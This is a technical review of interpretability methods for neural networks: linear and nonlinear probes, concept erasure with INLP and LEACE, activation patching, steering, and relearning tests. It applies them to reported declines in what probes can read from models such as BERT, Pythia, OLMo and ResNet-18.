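| No | Yes | The information reaches the output through another layer or position |
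| No | No | The network has erased the property here and no longer relies on it |

"Output" here has to mean all of the network's scores, not only its top answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example. Let the property Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the representation equal Z, and let the network's scores for the two answers be 0 and Z − 2. The first answer always wins, so the network is wrong whenever Z is 1, while a probe on the representation is right in all of those cases. The scores still determine Z, because the second score is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1. Comparing the probe with only the top answer might wrongly suggest that the output layer discarded the property.

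### Removing what a linear probe can read

One kind of intervention deletes the property from the representation, runs the rest of the network, and measures the damage. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this idea to BERT. They deleted properties with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property. Call its weight matrix W.
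2. Project every representation onto the nullspace of W, the set of vectors h for which Wh = 0. This classifier now gives every input the same scores.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations and project again. Stop when a new classifier scores no more than one point above always guessing the most common class.

The projection has to be repeated because a property can be readable in several ways. Suppose one coordinate gives the label exactly and another agrees with the label 80% of the time. If the first classifier reads only the exact coordinate, a new one can still reach 80% accuracy after the projection, so a second round has to remove the other coordinate too. If later layers use that coordinate to compute something else, removing it damages that computation as well.

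Elazar and colleagues therefore ran two controls. In one, they removed the same number of random directions to see how much damage any removal of that size would do. In the other, they gave the model the property's true labels as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

The table shows how often BERT predicted the right word. The words weren't masked in this experiment, so BERT could see each word it had to predict. It got about 94% right before any removal.

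| Property | Directions removed | Linear probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after INLP (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine labels | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse labels | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
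| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The coarse part-of-speech result is fairly convincing, because removing random dimensions did little harm and returning the labels restored full accuracy. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. INLP removed 738 of the representation's 768 dimensions, removing random dimensions did almost as much harm, and returning the labels raised accuracy only to 73.8%.

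A linear probe could read phrase boundaries well, yet removing them did no harm, so they were present but apparently unused at this layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses them earlier. When the words were masked, as in BERT's training, removing the phrase-end directions lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. A finding that a property is unused therefore applies only to the layer and kind of input tested.

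INLP often removes more than it has to. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess exactly when the average representation is the same for every class. Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that equalises the averages. For a yes-or-no property, let δ be the difference between the two class averages, μ the overall average, and Σ the covariance matrix of the representations. LEACE replaces h with

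h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction is one number per input, and its average differs by exactly 1 between the two classes. Subtracting that multiple of δ therefore makes the two classes' average representations equal, and it removes only one direction. For a property with 12 classes, LEACE removes at most 11 directions, whereas INLP removed 264 for BERT's 12 coarse parts of speech.

Equal averages are enough because of the convexity argument from the XOR example. Replacing each of a linear probe's scores with the average for its class can't raise a convex loss such as cross-entropy. If every class has the same average, this replacement gives every input the same prediction. The guarantee covers only linear predictors, convex losses and the data used to fit LEACE, so it doesn't extend to accuracy, which isn't a convex loss, or to MLP probes and the network's later layers, which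 are nonlinear.

This is a serious limitation when a linear probe's score has fallen. At the toy network's later checkpoint, the representation holds only the bits a and b, and the property is their XOR. The average representation is (½, ½) whether the bits match or differ, so δ is zero and LEACE leaves every representation unchanged. INLP also has nothing to remove, because the best linear classifier has zero weights. Yet a later layer could compute the XOR from a and b, and the output could depend entirely on it.

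If a network re-encodes a property nonlinearly, the effect of a linear removal shrinks along with the linear probe's score. A researcher who ran amnesic probing at both checkpoints might find large damage at the first and none at the second, and conclude that the network had stopped using the property. The two tests would agree only because both miss nonlinear encodings.

### Swapping activations

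A researcher can run a swap test, also known as activation patching, without guessing how the network encodes the property. She takes two inputs that differ only in the property, such as "The key by the door" and "The keys by the door". A language model should continue the first with "is" and the second with "are".

1. She runs both sentences and records the activations at one site.
2. She runs the singular sentence again, but replaces its activations at that site with those from the plural sentence.
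3. She checks whether the score for "are" has risen relative to the score for "is".

If replacing one activation with another changes the output, the two activations must differ, because everything else in the run stayed the same. The network acts as the decoder, so the encoding can be arbitrarily nonlinear. In the toy network, replacing (0, 0) with (0, 1) changes the XOR from 0 to 1, so an output that depends on the XOR changes too, even though LEACE had nothing to remove.

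She can also turn this into a lower bound in bits. She inserts activations from many new sentences into one fixed sentence and uses the model's choice of verb to guess whether each inserted noun was singular or plural. If she is right 90% of the time on a balanced set, Fano's inequality implies that the activations carry at least 0.53 bits of information about grammatical number.

A swap can also change the verb just by disrupting the computation, so the test has to show that the effect is specific to grammatical number. Activations from another singular sentence should leave "is" in place. Activations from a sentence about dogs should still change the verb to "are", which shows that the effect isn't tied to the word "keys". Swapping every position at once is uninformative, because the later layers then receive exactly what they received from the other sentence and must produce the same output.

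If a swap has no effect, the property may still be present. The later layers may not use it, or they may use another copy. For example, attention could have copied the noun's number to the last position several layers earlier, so that changing the noun's own activations comes too late to affect the output. Swapping several sites together can reveal such copies. But even if no combination changes the output, the result only shows whether the network uses the property, and the researcher still needs the tests from the previous sections to find out whether it is present.

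### Editing through a nonlinear probe

A researcher may want to change one property and leave the rest of the representation alone. With a linear probe, she can push the activations along the probe's weights. An MLP probe has no single direction to push along, so Li and colleagues, who could read the board state from their Othello model with MLP probes, used the probes' gradients to change the activations.

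"Emergent World Representations" (Li et al., 2023) tests whether a model trained to predict Othello moves uses the board state that probes can read from its activations. Li et al. chose a square and a new state for it, such as changing a black disc to white, then adjusted the activations in small steps that lowered the probe's cross-entropy for the new board. They repeated the adjustment at the following layers, because those layers could otherwise restore the old disc from activations that hadn't changed. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions contained an average of about 2.7 errors per position without the adjustment and about 0.1 with it.

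The edits also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, so the model can't have been relying on memorised games. This is strong evidence that its predictions depend on the board state the probe reads.

A failed edit would have been weaker evidence, because gradient steps can change the probe's output without affecting the network's, much as tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the code is nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues changed the same model's predictions by pushing activations along the linear directions for "mine" and "yours". When a linear probe fails on a checkpoint but an MLP probe still works, editing through the MLP probe can test whether the network uses the information that the probe decodes.

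### Steering and decoding can disagree

Steering means adding a vector to a network's activations to change its behaviour. A common way to compute the vector, called the difference of means, is to average the activations over each of two sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on how steering relates to decoding.

Nadaf (*Steerable but Not Decodable*, 2026) tested six language models on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Each steering vector was the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. He decoded the answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an earlier layer's activations. He counted decoding as successful if the right token was among the top ten in more than 10% of cases, and steering as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%.

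| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens fails | 10 | 1 |

In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced the right capital 88% of the time, but the logit lens had it in the top ten at most 5.6% of the time. Nadaf then trained MLP probes on the ten cases where only steering had worked, with shuffled labels as a control, and the probes could decode the answer in five of them. In instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, for example, an MLP had a word's first letter in its top ten 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the logit lens.

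Every decoder he tried failed on the other five cases, but three of them involve the colour of an object. There are so few colours that a probe can usually get the right one into its top ten without using the input. Across the six models, the MLP scored 82–88% on this task and the control scored 88–99%. When the control does that well, the test can't show that the answer is missing. Each task also had at most 95 input words, which is very little data for a probe that has to choose from a model's whole vocabulary.

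In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He also used the logit lens, but scored it by how often it ranked the right token first. Across 24 yes-or-no concepts and five models, the lens's highest score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. He predicts that difference-of-means steering will fail where an MLP probe succeeds and the logit lens does not. In three of the five groups of prompts he studied in detail on Gemma-2-2B, an MLP probe first recovered more than half of the answers at layer 11 or earlier, but the logit lens recovered none before layer 16. Steering worked only at late layers, where the lens had begun to succeed.

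Part of that correlation comes from concepts that the lens could not detect and steering could not change. Among concepts with a lens score above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, though it stayed above 0.8 in the larger ones. Billa also calls the concepts at these layers nonlinearly encoded, but his results contradict this. A trained logistic regression classified a concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect. The concept was therefore linearly readable, but not along the directions that the model's output layer uses.

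Billa's vectors also differ from Nadaf's in that they point towards an answer, such as "Spanish". He computed each one by subtracting the average for prompts with other answers from the average for prompts with that answer. Nadaf's vectors seem to act as instructions, such as "give the capital", and mostly yield unrelated tokens when passed through the output layer. The one for capitals worked best around the sixth or seventh of Llama's 32 layers, which left many layers to compute the answer. The model may have computed it only after he added the instruction, so Nadaf's ten cases don't show that the answer was hidden in the original activations.

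When a probe's score falls, steering gives weaker evidence than a swap does that the network still uses the property. A swap inserts activations that the network produced from a real input, so an effect specific to the property shows that those activations carried it. Steering adds a vector from outside, so its success shows only that later layers respond to that vector. They may do so through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, as Makelov and colleagues found in work that Nadaf cites.

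Difference-of-means steering misses the same encodings as LEACE, because its vector is δ. If a network has re-encoded a property so that the class averages are equal, as in the XOR example, δ is zero and steering with it has no effect. If δ is clearly nonzero, a linear probe can recover at least some information about the property.

### Steering across training checkpoints

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested steering throughout the training of Pythia-1.4B. Each prompt paired several names with items, added distracting text, and then asked for the item that went with one name. When the model answered wrongly, they pushed its activations away from that answer and towards either the correct item or the item their linear probe predicted. They also tried a push of the same length in a random direction. The table shows how many wrong answers each push corrected.

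| Training step | Wrong answers | Towards the correct item | Towards the probe's item | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

The model already responded to this information by step 8,000, when pushing towards the correct item repaired 80% of the errors. The probe-guided results improved mostly after that, probably in part because the probe chose better targets. Ravulapalli and Chadha can't say how much of the improvement this explains, because the saved results don't record which targets were right and the layer they steered changed between checkpoints.

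Counting only repaired errors also misses the correct answers that steering makes wrong. At step 8,000, probe-guided steering lowered accuracy over all prompts from 25.5% to 23.8%. At the end of training, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

They also checked whether the output layer discards information about the correct item when the model answers wrongly. They trained linear decoders on the final representation and on the model's scores for the candidate items, then compared them on 193 errors from the end of training. The decoder trained on the scores had a slightly lower loss, by 0.007, and the 95% interval for the difference easily included zero. They found no sign of discarded information, but with 20 training examples per item, the test could have missed some.

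### When behaviour changes before the representation

Fine-tuning can stop a network from producing something long before it changes how the network represents it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial grammar in which each symbol expands into a pair of lower-level symbols, and so on down to the tokens the model reads. In the main experiment, every symbol had six alternative expansions. The researchers trained transformers on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six.

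They measured three things:

- how often the model generated the deleted expansions
- how similar its representations were when a deleted expansion replaced a kept one with the same meaning
- how well it predicted a permitted continuation after a context full of deleted expansions

The share of deleted expansions in the model's output soon fell from a half to nearly zero. But the model still used them to interpret its input. The representations stayed almost identical, and the model still predicted about as well as possible from contexts that contained these expansions. The similarity fell and the predictions got worse only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

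Luo and colleagues attribute the slow change to noise in the weight updates. With learning rate η, t updates move a weight a distance proportional to ηt if they all push in the same direction, and to η√t if their directions are random. Reaching a given distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. With a learning rate ten times smaller, suppression would take ten times as long and the representational change a hundred times as long. The results at three learning rates fitted this pattern. When the researchers changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already unlikely, the representations still changed on the same schedule.

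A probe's score could therefore start to fall long after the network's behaviour has changed, and the training objective may not be pushing against the property by then. The slow change isn't strictly erasure either. Deleted expansions and kept ones with the same meaning had nearly shared a representation, and the similarity fell because the model began to represent them differently. Their representations moved apart instead of colliding, so they still distinguished the two expansions, even though the model had stopped recognising that both meant the same thing.

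The pattern also appeared in a small transformer trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model had almost stopped generating French well before step 100. Luo and colleagues compared its representations of coherent French sentences with its representations of shuffled versions, and the two became much more alike only after about step 100. In two Qwen2.5-Coder models fine-tuned on particular code formatting, the researchers found a similar gap between the change in output and the change in representations only in some cases.

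Machine unlearning gives clearer cases of a property that is present but has no visible effect on the output. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, four unlearning methods cut the network's own accuracy on the forgotten class to almost zero, but linear probes still identified 70% to 83% of the images in that class. In a network retrained without the class, probes identified 45%.

*Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison in vertical federated learning, where several parties each hold different features of the same examples and share intermediate representations. On chest X-rays, a method called boundary unlearning reduced the network's accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%. A linear probe could still tell that class from the others with 94.7% accuracy, about 15 points higher than on a retrained network. When the method ran for 20 passes through the data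 instead of one, the probe's accuracy was still 95.4%, while the network's accuracy on the other classes fell from 89.3% to 68.2%.

A low probe score can also result from general damage to the representation rather than selective forgetting. Another method in the same study lowered probe accuracy on the X-rays to 69.9%, 9.4 points below the retrained network, but accuracy on the remaining classes was only 34.3%, compared with 92.8% after retraining. When a probe's score falls between checkpoints, probing a few unrelated properties would help detect such damage.

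### Relearning speed

Another test is to fine-tune the network on a few examples of what it seems to have lost and measure how quickly its performance returns. The baseline is a network that never learned the property. In the bilingual experiment, Luo and colleagues reintroduced French at different points in training. The model recovered it immediately if its representations hadn't yet changed, and much less well once they had.

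*Erased, but Not Gone* applied the test to image classifiers that had unlearned a class, using five images of that class. The table gives the probe results and the number of epochs before accuracy on the class reached 90%.

| Method | Linear probe on forgotten class (%) | Epochs to relearn | Successful runs | Accuracy on other classes at that point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 45.1 | 44–48 | 7 of 10 | 36–58 |
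| SCRUB | 46.0 | 4–5 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| SSD | 70.2 | 25–35 | 3 of 3 | 79–83 |
| POUR-D | 70.2 | 15–16 | 2 of 3 | 77–78 |
| Amnesiac | 74.7 | not reached | 0 of 3 | – |

SSD and POUR-D fit the expected pattern, since they left more readable information than retraining did and their networks relearned the class faster. SCRUB and Amnesiac don't fit it. SCRUB relearned fastest even though its probe score was close to the baseline, but by then its accuracy on all other classes was zero. It had probably begun assigning almost every image to the forgotten class, which requires no information about what the class looks like. Amnesiac had the highest probe score in the table but did not relearn the class within the time allowed.

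The tests can disagree because relearning changes the weights, and its speed depends on how easily gradient descent can change them. For example, suppose a network has two weights, w and v, with representation w·a and output v·w·a, where a is +1 or −1. The gradient for v is proportional to w, and the gradient for w is proportional to v.

| w | v | Does the representation contain a? | What relearning does |
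|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes | The first step changes v, and the output depends on a again |
| 0 | 1 | No | The first step changes w, and the output depends on a again |
| 0 | 0 | No | Both gradients are zero, so nothing changes |

Relearning is equally fast in the first two rows, although only the first representation contains a. In the last two rows, neither representation contains any information about a, yet one network relearns at once and the other never does. Fast relearning therefore shows that the weights are close to a solution, but it doesn't show that the representation still contains the property.

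Relearning tests the representation only if the researcher freezes every layer up to the site in question and fine-tunes just the layers after it. Those layers then act as a nonlinear probe that starts from the network's own weights. As with any nonlinear probe, the researcher needs a baseline from an untrained network.

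## Three documented declines examined

Published declines rarely come with the full set of tests. In 2020, Kleinman and colleagues reported that networks gained and then lost usable information their task did not require. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that training made irrelevant image features harder to read. Both papers came out five years before the injectivity results, when it was easier to interpret a low probe score as lost information. In 2025, Li and Subramani reported a decline in word identity in two language models.

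| Test | Kleinman and colleagues' class information | Hermann and Lampinen's image features | Li and Subramani's word identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores over training | Yes | Before and after only | Yes |
| Linear probe | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nonlinear probe | Yes | No | On finished models only |
| Control task | No | No | Yes |

None of the three studies measured description length, tried to reconstruct the input, or used a causal intervention to test whether the network still relied on the property whose probe accuracy had fallen.

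### Checkerboards and odd or even classes

Kleinman and colleagues began with a task from neuroscience. The input describes a checkerboard of red and green squares and two targets, one red and one green, placed left and right. The network must choose the side whose target matches the board's dominant colour. The side of the red target is random each trial, so the answer is the XOR of two bits, the dominant colour and the arrangement of the targets. The answer alone gives no information about the dominant colour, so a layer can hold everything the output needs and zero bits about that colour.

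After 100 epochs of training, a network with layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 ReLU units had about 1 bit of usable information about the answer in its three-unit layer and about zero about the colour. Earlier layers had more colour information. In a plot of the three-unit layer's activations, the points for red and green boards overlapped. The last layer of a wider network also had little colour information: almost none of the possible 3.32 bits with 10 colours, and a small part of the possible 4.32 bits with 20.

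Most of these declines occur from layer to layer. In the 10- and 20-colour networks, the last layer had almost no colour information at any point in training, so there was no decline over checkpoints. There was one when the researchers first trained the networks to report the colour for 20 epochs and then switched to the usual task. Colour information rose during this pretraining, fell after the switch, and levelled off well above zero. In the two-colour network, red and green boards still had separate representations for one of the two answers. Longer pretraining left more colour information behind and lowered accuracy on new examples. So a network may keep a property that its task no longer requires, depending on the weights it starts from.

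The zero in the three-unit layer comes close to demonstrating erasure. The decoder had hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units and only three numbers to read, so a nonlinear code would have to be quite intricate for the decoder to miss it. A ReLU layer this narrow can also easily give different inputs exactly the same activations. But the decoder could still have missed a very small difference. This is easy to check because, without the random noise that the researchers added to the board's colours, the two-colour task has just four inputs, and each answer is correct for two of them. If the two inputs with the same answer produce identical activations, the network has erased the colour of noise-free boards. If the activations differ, the researcher can compare the difference with the spread that the noise causes.

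In the better-known result, Kleinman and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten numbered classes. They trained a ResNet-18 only to predict whether an image's class number was odd or even, so aeroplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships shared one label. Identifying a class takes 3.32 bits. The label supplies 1 of them, and the remaining 2.32 are needed to pick out the class from the five that share that label.

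The last layer's usable information about the ten classes rose at first, although the network never received those labels. Around epoch 100, this information fell to the 1 bit that the odd-or-even label implies. A decoder with only that bit could name the right class one time in five. Meanwhile, the network's accuracy on its own task kept improving and ended at about 96%.

The fall depended heavily on how they trained the network:

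| Setting | Usable information about the detailed classes |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18, batch size 64 or 128 | Rises, then falls |
| ResNet-18, batch size 256, 512 or 1,024 | Doesn't fall to the coarse-label level |
| ResNet-18, initial learning rate 0.05, 0.075 or 0.1 | Rises, then falls |
| ResNet-18, initial learning rate 0.01 or 0.001 | Rises and doesn't fall |
| All-CNN, a different image classifier | Rises, then falls most of the way |
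| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, trained on 20 groups of classes | No visible rise and fall, but ends close to the coarse-label level |

Kleinman and colleagues attribute the fall to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which is stronger with small batches and large learning rates. The other networks may instead have needed more time, since a batch size of 512 gives a quarter as many updates per epoch as 128, and a lower learning rate makes each update smaller. Luo and colleagues' account of slow change through noisy updates would predict this too.

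The link between the fall in information and higher accuracy is also weaker than it might look. Accuracy was 96.5% and 96.8% at learning rates of 0.075 and 0.05, where the information fell, and 95.8% at 0.01, where it didn't. Accuracy was clearly worse only at 0.001, where it was 92%.

The researchers offer three possible reasons why they saw no rise and fall on CIFAR-100. The training settings may not have suited the task, the groups may resemble their member classes too closely, or 500 images per class may be too few. They produced the pattern deliberately by training on all 100 classes for the first 20 epochs, which raised final accuracy on the groups from 83.5% to 85.6%. This shows better generalisation, but it isn't evidence of what happened to the detailed information after the switch.

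Their decoder for the photographs had two hidden layers, of 200 and 100 units. They trained it on 7,500 images and scored it on 2,500. It could have learned a simple nonlinear code such as an XOR, so the fall is evidence against the network having merely moved the classes into such a code. But usable information is only a lower bound on the information present, and this decoder was poorly suited to finding a small-scale encoding. Its heavy dropout and penalty on large weights both make it harder to learn a rule that depends on tiny differences.

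In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) give a good reason to suspect a small-scale encoding. They studied neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. In neural collapse, the last-layer representations of training images with the same label converge towards a single point late in training. Complete collapse would erase the distinctions between any finer classes within a label. To test whether this happens, they merged the CIFAR-10 classes in pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five resulting labels.

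At one stage of training, the representations formed ten clusters, one for each original class. Later, after the network had reached 100% accuracy on its training images, they formed five. This sequence resembles the rise and fall in usable information, but each of the five clusters still contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes.

To measure how much information about the original classes had survived, Yang and colleagues used t-SNE, which places similar representations close together on a plane. They split each merged class into two clusters on that plane, then trained a linear probe on the original representations with the clusters as labels. They matched clusters to class names in whichever way gave the best score. The probe identified the original class of more than 93% of test images, about as many as a probe trained on the true class labels, compared with 50%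 for guessing from the merged label alone.

Fano's inequality turns this accuracy into a bound in bits. With ten classes and an error rate e of 0.07, the remaining uncertainty is at most

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) + e log₂ 9 ≈ 0.59 bits

The representation therefore contained at least 2.73 of the possible 3.32 bits, while the merged labels alone account for 2.32. A linear probe could recover the additional information even though the classes seemed to have collapsed.

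The finer clusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs of training. Yang and colleagues also prove a related result for a simplified network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on four clusters of points that share two labels. Under their assumptions, clusters with the same label keep separate representations. The effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet models but not in VGG, an older design. With the official groups of CIFAR-100, the network mixed similar classes, such as bicycles and motorcycles, but kept them apart from buses and trains. Random groups gave much clearer separation.

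This later test addresses the same question but is not an exact replication. Its main experiment used five labels instead of two and measured probe accuracy instead of usable information. A network that groups five classes under each label might discard more information than one that groups two. For the 2020 ResNet-18, we can conclude only that the ten classes became unusable to a small nonlinear decoder trained on 7,500 images. I would not call that erasure, and the 2023 result makes a small-scale encoding at least as plausible.

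To settle the question, a researcher could repeat the odd-or-even experiment and save checkpoints from before and after epoch 100. At each checkpoint, she would subtract from every representation the average for its predicted label, then rescale the remainder to a standard size. The predicted label is computed from the representation, so this step can't add information about the ten classes. She would then train linear and nonlinear probes without dropout, on as many images as possible. If the probes recover the classes at the later checkpoint, the network had re-encoded them at a smaller scale. If they fail, she would still need to check whether images from different classes have identical activations at the stored precision.

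### Shape, texture and colour

Hermann and Lampinen built their images so that they knew every feature of each image. One dataset shows ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, with 100 versions of each combination. The other shows a large letter made of small copies of a different letter, where the large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. They trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to report one feature while the others varied independently of it. They then trained linear probes on the upper layers to decode every feature, and did the same for an untrained network.

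Probes could already read a good deal of information from the untrained networks. A linear probe on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified colour perfectly. On the letter images, probes at that layer identified both the large and the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. In ResNet-50, probes identified the letters about 25% of the time.

Training made the target feature easier to decode unless probe accuracy was already at the ceiling. Accuracy for the irrelevant features generally fell below its level in the untrained model but stayed above chance. This happened in both architectures and on both datasets. The researchers call it suppression and note that the features are "not completely compressed away".

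Even a useful feature can become harder to read during training. In one experiment, shape and colour always went together in the training images, so AlexNet could solve the task with either. Colour became almost perfectly readable, while the readability of shape fell below its level in the untrained network at two of the three layers tested. The probes were trained on images in which the features varied independently, so a shape probe couldn't succeed by reading colour. When shape only partly predicted the target, its readability stayed roughly constant as the correlation between the two features grew, and rose slightly above the untrained level only when they matched 90% of the time.

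Probe accuracy for the irrelevant features stayed above chance, so we can rule out complete erasure, but we can't tell how much of the fall was a partial loss. A linear probe would miss a feature that the network had combined with another one, as in the Othello model. For example, a network trained to recognise shape might encode colour differently for each shape. A single linear probe for colour would then do badly, while separate colour probes for triangles and squares would do well.

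Small-scale encoding is a less likely explanation here than in the ResNet-18 experiment, because the researchers tried six settings for the penalty on large weights, including no penalty, with six learning rates. The information may also have been lost, because both classifiers use ReLU units and pooling, and the researchers had narrowed AlexNet's last two hidden layers to 29 units each for the coloured shapes.

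The two measurements also differ in a way unrelated to training. The researchers normalised the images, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, for the trained networks but not for the untrained one. Normalising is reversible, so it loses no information, but it can change which ReLU units are active and therefore how well a linear probe does. The comparison should use the same inputs for the trained and untrained networks.

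A separate experiment tested nonlinear decoders on small networks with 32-bit inputs. One feature was easy to compute from the first 16 bits with a linear rule, and the other was the XOR of two of the remaining bits. The XOR agreed with the correct answer 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy feature did. When the easy feature agreed 80% of the time, the networks relied on it more than on the more reliable XOR.

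Linear probes couldn't read the XOR well from these networks, and decoders with 64 hidden units did only slightly better. The XOR wasn't linearly readable before training either, so its low score wasn't a decline, and the networks may never have learned to compute it. The result therefore doesn't rule out a nonlinear code for suppressed features.

Probes could still read individual input bits with about 80% accuracy, even from the half of the input that didn't help with the task. If both bits of the XOR were readable that well and the errors were independent, combining the two readings would give the right XOR 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), since the result is correct when both readings are right or both are wrong. Modest losses on two simple features can therefore cause a large loss on a property that depends on both.

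Probe accuracy for the easy feature did fall in one version of this experiment, where the feature agreed with the answer only 65% of the time. Accuracy was about 75% before training, rose sharply at first, and then fell as the network learned the XOR, though it stayed above chance. Of the study's results, this is the most similar to the rise and fall in the odd-or-even experiment. The nonlinear results the researchers discuss concern the XOR, so they don't explain this fall.

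A researcher could run a decisive test with the coloured shapes because she can render two images that differ only in colour. She would save checkpoints throughout training on shape and give every network the same normalised images. At each layer, she would fit a linear and a nonlinear probe for colour, plus a separate linear colour probe for each shape. If the nonlinear probe or the per-shape probes recover the lost accuracy, the network has re-encoded colour. If neither does, she would compare the activations for the matched pairs. Identical activations would show that the network had erased the difference. If the activations differ, she would measure how much noise makes the pair indistinguishable, and whether that amount shrank during training.

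### Word identity in language models

Li and Subramani trained probes to identify a word's lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share, and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. Their English data contained 54,816 words, with 7,848 lexemes and eight kinds of inflection. For a word split into several tokens, they used the last token's representation.

One study probed checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B from step 5,000 to step 734,000 and of Pythia-6.9B from step 1 to step 111,000. In both models, probe accuracy for lexemes was highest at early checkpoints and fell as training continued, while accuracy for inflection stayed high throughout. Pythia's first checkpoint is almost untrained, so at least part of the early accuracy came from random weights passing on the identity of the input tokens. The decline therefore needn't mean that the model lost something it had learned.

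The stable inflection scores are evidence against general damage to the representation. But the researchers acknowledge that the tasks aren't equally difficult. Choosing among eight inflections is much easier than choosing among thousands of lexemes, and the average lexeme appears only seven times in the dataset. Most errors involved rare words. If a word's representation began to vary more with context, a probe would need more examples of each word, and lexeme accuracy could fall for that reason alone.

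Li and Subramani suggest that lexical identity becomes increasingly nonlinear in deeper layers. The same explanation might apply to the decline over training, but they report no MLP results for the intermediate checkpoints, and the finished models offer limited support for it. The table gives lexeme accuracy in per cent at five depths.

| Depth | Pythia-6.9B, linear | Pythia-6.9B, MLP | OLMo-2-7B, linear | OLMo-2-7B, MLP |
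|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0 | 97.6 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| 25% | 92.8 | 89.1 | 88.3 | 87.7 |
| 50% | 86.5 | 82.3 | 75.5 | 83.3 |
| 75% | 82.9 | 68.3 | 80.8 | 84.5 |
| 100% | 77.2 | 65.5 | 76.3 | 62.1 |

In Pythia, the MLP never beat the linear probe. In OLMo, it beat the linear probe at two depths but did much worse at the last layer. The MLP had a larger advantage in some other models. Halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, it scored 90.1% and the linear probe 61.0%.

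The MLP's failures are weak evidence against a nonlinear code, because it had only 64 hidden units. The linear probe has about 32 million weights, one for each pairing of the 4,096 coordinates with the 7,848 lexemes. The MLP has about 764,000, and all the information it uses to tell the lexemes apart must pass through its 64 hidden units. Unlike the nonlinear probes recommended earlier, it can't represent every function that the linear probe can, so it may have scored lower only because it was too narrow.

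Its successes are hard to interpret as well. The researchers trained the MLP with cross-entropy but fitted the linear probe by ridge regression, which predicts a 1 for the right lexeme and a 0 for all the others. With many classes, this method can fail even when a linear classifier would succeed. Suppose a representation is a single number, and three equally common words, A, B and C, have the values −1, 0 and 1. Least squares gives them these scores:

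- A: 1/3 − x/2
- B: 1/3
- C: 1/3 + x/2

B never has the highest score on its own. At x = 0, all three tie, and any small deviation gives A or C the highest score. But a linear probe with scores of −x for A, 1/2 for B and x for C gets every case right, and softmax training can find such a rule. An MLP may therefore beat ridge regression because of how it is trained, even if the code is linear.

The ridge penalty is unlikely to have caused the decline. It was 0.01 in total, or less than a millionth per word across tens of thousands of training words. Activations would have to become extremely small before a penalty of that size affected the score much.

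The control task doesn't settle the matter either. Li and Subramani gave each distinct word form a random label. Selectivity was low for lexemes, and they conclude that the high accuracy in early layers mostly reflects surface correlations. But a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme. If a representation identifies words perfectly, a probe can map "walked" to "walk" as easily as to a random label. Both accuracies are then high, so we should expect selectivity, the difference between them, to be low.

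The Chinese data shows this most clearly. It has 11,237 word forms and 11,184 lexemes, so almost every lexeme has a single form, and the real task is nearly the same as the control task with the labels renamed. Linear selectivity for Chinese lexemes was within about 0.003 of zero in every model, even where accuracy was 98%. English has about one and a half forms per lexeme, so a probe can benefit somewhat from what "walk" and "walked" have in common. In Pythia, lexeme accuracy fell from 98.0% at the input to 77.2% at the last layer, while control accuracy fell from 98.2% to 63.1%.

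Over training, lexeme accuracy fell while selectivity gradually rose, so accuracy on the control task, which tests arbitrary facts about individual word forms, must have fallen even more. This would fit a representation that increasingly groups related forms together, but it could also mean that the probe needed more examples as training progressed.

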